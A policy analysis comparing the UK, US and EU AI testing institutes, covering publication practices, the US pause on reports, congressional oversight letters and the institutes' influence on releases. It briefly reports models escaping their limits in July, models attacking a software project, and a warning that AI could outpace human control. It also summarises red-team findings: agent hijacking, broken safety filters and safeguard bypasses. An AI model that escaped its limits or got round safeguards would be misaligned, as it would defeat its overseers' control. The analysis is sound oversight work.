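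Small differences in these totals mean little. Someone who cares mainly about testing before release could reasonably give the EU 1 for access, and someone who doubts that the Commission enforces its rules on the jobs staff take after leaving could take off another point. With both changes, the EU would still come first, with 6. Hanretty and Koop's objection to equal weights also applies here, since a ban on publication may do more harm than an annual budget.

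The score doesn't measure competence or courage. The EU AI Office has twice the UK institute's total, but the UK institute has published far more about what particular models can do. The six questions also don't cover pressure from a foreign government. In September, for example, the White House asked developers to hold back new models from the UK institute, and no British rule on directors or budgets would have prevented that request.

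### What the UK institute publishes and what it holds back

The UK institute has become more willing to name products. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five language models identified only by colour names. In 2026 the AI Security Institute named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in its results on open-weight models, and explained that it chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It also described its tests, which were narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and long attacks on simulated networks. Its December report on OpenAI's Astra models showed that it would also name closed models, at least when the developer cooperated.

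It still withholds a lot, including much of the detail in its private reports to developers. Most of this is reasonable. For example, a report that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards against biological misuse should not be published while the model is in use.

Timing and selection are harder to defend. Readers don't know how many closed models the institute has tested without publishing anything, so they can't tell whether the published results are typical or just the ones a developer was happy to have published. A list of the models tested and the dates the tests were completed would reveal no secrets. The institute could add details of each test later, or explain why it was withholding them.

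### Why the US centre stopped publishing

The American retreat began with the testing agreements. The Commerce Department announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, but by 11 May the announcement was gone from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Visitors to the page first saw an error message and were later redirected to the centre's page.

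On 2 June President Trump signed the order that set up a voluntary review of models before release and gave much of the work to other agencies. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

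A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The centre would continue to test models and share its findings inside government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources.

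The Journal's sources linked the pause to fears that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also described a dispute over responsibilities, as some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

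Fear of misuse justifies keeping test questions and attack methods secret, but not withholding every result, because a government can report that a model broke into a simulated network without explaining how. The dispute between agencies therefore probably explains part of the pause, though nobody has published the instruction.

The pause was also only partial. In July NIST's website carried *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during their tests. So CAISI could still publish an unfavourable finding about a Chinese model. That fits its mandate to follow the competition with China, but a selective pause is worse for its reputation than a complete one, because foreign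 readers will assume it is withholding unflattering results about American models.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents anyway.

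### What Congress asked

Senator Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, was the first to object. On 30 June he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that businesses had been able to avoid unsafe Chinese models because the centre published the weaknesses it found in DeepSeek's. He accepted that the NSA should have a role and wanted it to work with the centre.

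Five Democratic senators asked broader questions in a letter to six senior officials on 3 August, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They asked which agencies judge a model's risk and decide on its release, and what role the centre and other agencies play. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing and how a company could challenge a decision. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

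Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary about the centre in particular. Khanna asked for the specific justification for the removal of Collin Burns and Chris Fall, the deletion of documents about the testing agreements, and the block on model assessments. The Commerce Department had said that Fall's appointment was always temporary, so Khanna's description of his departure as a removal is disputed.

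In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Khanna also wrote that the centre had dropped this subject from its latest published assessments, and asked whether it would test future models for propaganda. The deadline for a reply was 1 September.

Neither letter had legal force, because the signers belonged to the minority party, which can ask questions but normally cannot issue a subpoena. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint was about the whole department, not the centre in particular.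 If a phone call can stop an institute's reports, at least one committee needs a legal right to see them.

### Did anyone fix the faults?

Evaluators can judge an institute's influence by starting from something that changed, such as a product, a release date or a law, and asking whether it would have changed without the institute. This is a better method than counting reports or citations, which are weak evidence of influence.

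Repaired faults provide the clearest evidence of influence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the UK science department's annual report for 2025 to 2026, write that the UK institute found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Showing that the institute had influence also requires knowing how many of these the developers fixed, how serious they were, and whether the companies' own testers would have found them in time.

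Developers have supplied some of the missing detail. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. The product was already on sale, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on its protections against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to changes in the product.

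In the same month, Anthropic reported that British and American testers had repeatedly broken the filters it uses to block dangerous requests. One attack led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than just repair them. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a weakness in its own product.

The two institutes' records have since diverged. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none that the US centre found. The centre may have found less, it may have reported its findings through secret channels, or the companies may have left them out. Developers have an obvious reason to describe the faults they fixed and omit those they chose not to fix.

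### Did anyone change a release?

The most dramatic change to a release came from the US government. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the five senators' letter, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The department first cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be what the senators call a "narrow" way round the models' safeguards.

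Someone in or near the government found that weakness or judged it serious, but the public doesn't know whether the US centre played either role. The episode shows that test results can change a release, but not that the centre's results did. The secrecy around the decision also prevents the public from crediting the centre if its staff were right, or criticising it if they exaggerated.

No comparable British case is publicly known. The UK institute may have persuaded a developer to wait a week or add a safeguard before launch, and both sides would have reasons to keep this private. But the institute's most alarming published result, on the Astra models' hacking ability, came out after the first of those models went on sale.

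Its influence on government is easier to see. According to Transformer, it has more weight across Whitehall than the US centre has in Washington, helps shape regulation, and works in partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre. These are channels for influence, but it is harder to find a decision that came through one of them.

### One letter and what followed

The best recent candidate is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026. In it, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that no reliable evidence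 showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the directors as "highly uncertain" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to control them. But they added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way. If that is right, a government that waits for proof will act too late. The argument is sound, but it could justify almost any precaution, so it needs evidence that others can check. AISI provided some on the day of publication in its *Technical primer*, which explains that AI agents already write code and run experiments while people still set the research priorities, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

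Burnham told MPs about the letter the next day and announced several measures. Putting the events in order helps to show which ones the letter could have caused.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Could the letter have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports that Burnham wants a global AI deal through the G20 | September | No |
| Extra money for testing | October | No |
| Burnham questions the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 28 November | No, though earlier briefings from the institute might have |
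| Institute's letter | 29 November | |
| Burnham sets out four principles for an international agreement | 30 November | Perhaps in part, but MPs had made similar proposals on 18 November |
| Burnham announces an AI Cabinet committee | 30 November | Perhaps, but the timing suggests earlier planning |
| Burnham orders a review of government cyber defences | 30 November | No; it followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions |

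The Prime Minister's Office credits Burnham's conclusions to conversations with both the institute and the leaders of AI companies "over recent days". The letter therefore probably repeated in writing advice the prime minister had already heard, and was timed for a hearing that was already scheduled. Burnham may have wanted it partly as public support for decisions the government had more or less taken. If so, the letter had less influence on those decisions, but the institute was no less important. A prime minister who needs scientific backing for a new policy, and gets it from the institute's directors, is relying on the institute's reputation.

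The letter is also some evidence of independence, because its message was awkward for a government that promotes AI as a source of growth and for companies that sell products protected by the safety techniques in question. But not every developer will have disliked it, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". A prime minister who preferred not to publish such a letter could have kept it private, and nobody outside would have known about the warning.

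The Cabinet committee is the measure most likely to matter. Burnham will chair it, and its task is to exploit AI's opportunities and manage the technology safely. A Cabinet committee's decisions bind the whole government, so this one could settle disputes between the departments that acquired parts of AI policy in July. It could decide that the institute should have a legal right of access to models that companies use only internally, which is where AI systems would build their successors. It could instead spend most of its time on AI adoption in the public sector. Governments keep such committees' papers secret for decades, so outsiders will have to judge the committee by the bills and budgets that follow. None had followed by 5 December, but only five days had passed.

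### What became of advisory boards' recommendations

Advisory boards are easier to track because many number their recommendations. In its first annual report, published in May 2023, the US National AI Advisory Committee asked the government to put someone in charge of AI at every department and agency, strengthen coordination in the White House, and give NIST more money for its AI work.

The first two requests were met in October 2023, when President Biden ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers and created a White House AI council. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that April the White House budget office told agencies to keep the officers, which suggests that the recommendation had some practical merit. It is less clear whether the committee caused these changes, because members of Congress and others were asking for similar posts in 2023. The request for money was less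 successful, and the US centre still has only $10 million a year.

In November 2023 the committee recommended a system for reporting harm caused by AI, like those that doctors use to report the side effects of medicines. Congress has not created one. Appointing an official costs little and needs no vote, whereas a reporting system needs money, staff and probably a law that companies would oppose.

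The United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI had a better record. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), made seven recommendations, including an international scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments and a global fund to help poorer countries use AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created both the panel and the dialogue. Governments were more cautious about the fund and asked the secretary-general for voluntary funding options.

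Governments acted on two large recommendations in eleven months, which is fast for the UN. But they adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to set up the panel and the dialogue, only three days after the final report came out. They had negotiated the text for months, so the final report cannot have persuaded them. The advisory body's interim report of December 2023 and its members' conversations with diplomats may have done so.

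The UN body's main advantage was that governments already had to agree on something by a fixed date, while the American committee had no such deadline. A board that wants its advice used should find out when the next bill, budget or treaty text will be finalized and deliver a draft several months earlier. A government that wants to show it has listened could publish a yearly table listing every recommendation, what it decided and why. This would take an official a few days.

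### Do institutes only lend companies credibility?

Some critics think the institutes mainly benefit the companies. A developer can announce that government scientists tested its new model, and many customers will take this as approval, even though the UK institute has always refused to call any system safe. The company can then release the model on its planned date. On this view, voluntary testing is worse than no testing because it reduces the demand for a law.

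There is good evidence for part of this. After three years of working with developers to improve safety techniques, the UK institute's own directors told the prime minister that current techniques have significant limitations. Closer cooperation also did not prevent the incidents in July, when models escaped their limits. Those models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the longest relationships with the British and American testers.

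Outside testing has led to some changes in companies' conduct, however. OpenAI repaired its agent, and Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards after outside testers broke them. The institutes have also published findings unflattering to the companies, including the British account of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacking a software project. The White House insisted on seeing new models before the British did, which it would have had little reason to do if the tests were only for show.

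The evidence fits a more limited criticism, that institutes change how companies protect their models but have had little visible effect on whether or when companies release them. Fixing a fault is cheap, helps the developer avoid embarrassment and doesn't delay the release, whereas holding back a model for three months is very expensive and gives competitors an advantage. Voluntary cooperation is therefore likely to produce fixes much more often than delayed or cancelled releases.

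It is harder to judge whether testing delays legislation. British ministers have defended voluntary testing when MPs and peers asked for a law, which supports critics who say it does. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used the institute's work to argue for a regulator, and the November letter made inaction harder to defend.

Access agreements could reduce undeserved credit by requiring any developer that mentions a government test to link to the institute's own summary of it. The institute should also publish yearly totals for each developer, showing how many serious faults the institute reported and how many the company fixed before release, fixed later or left alone. These totals would let outsiders see whether a company acts on its testers' findings, without giving attackers anything useful.
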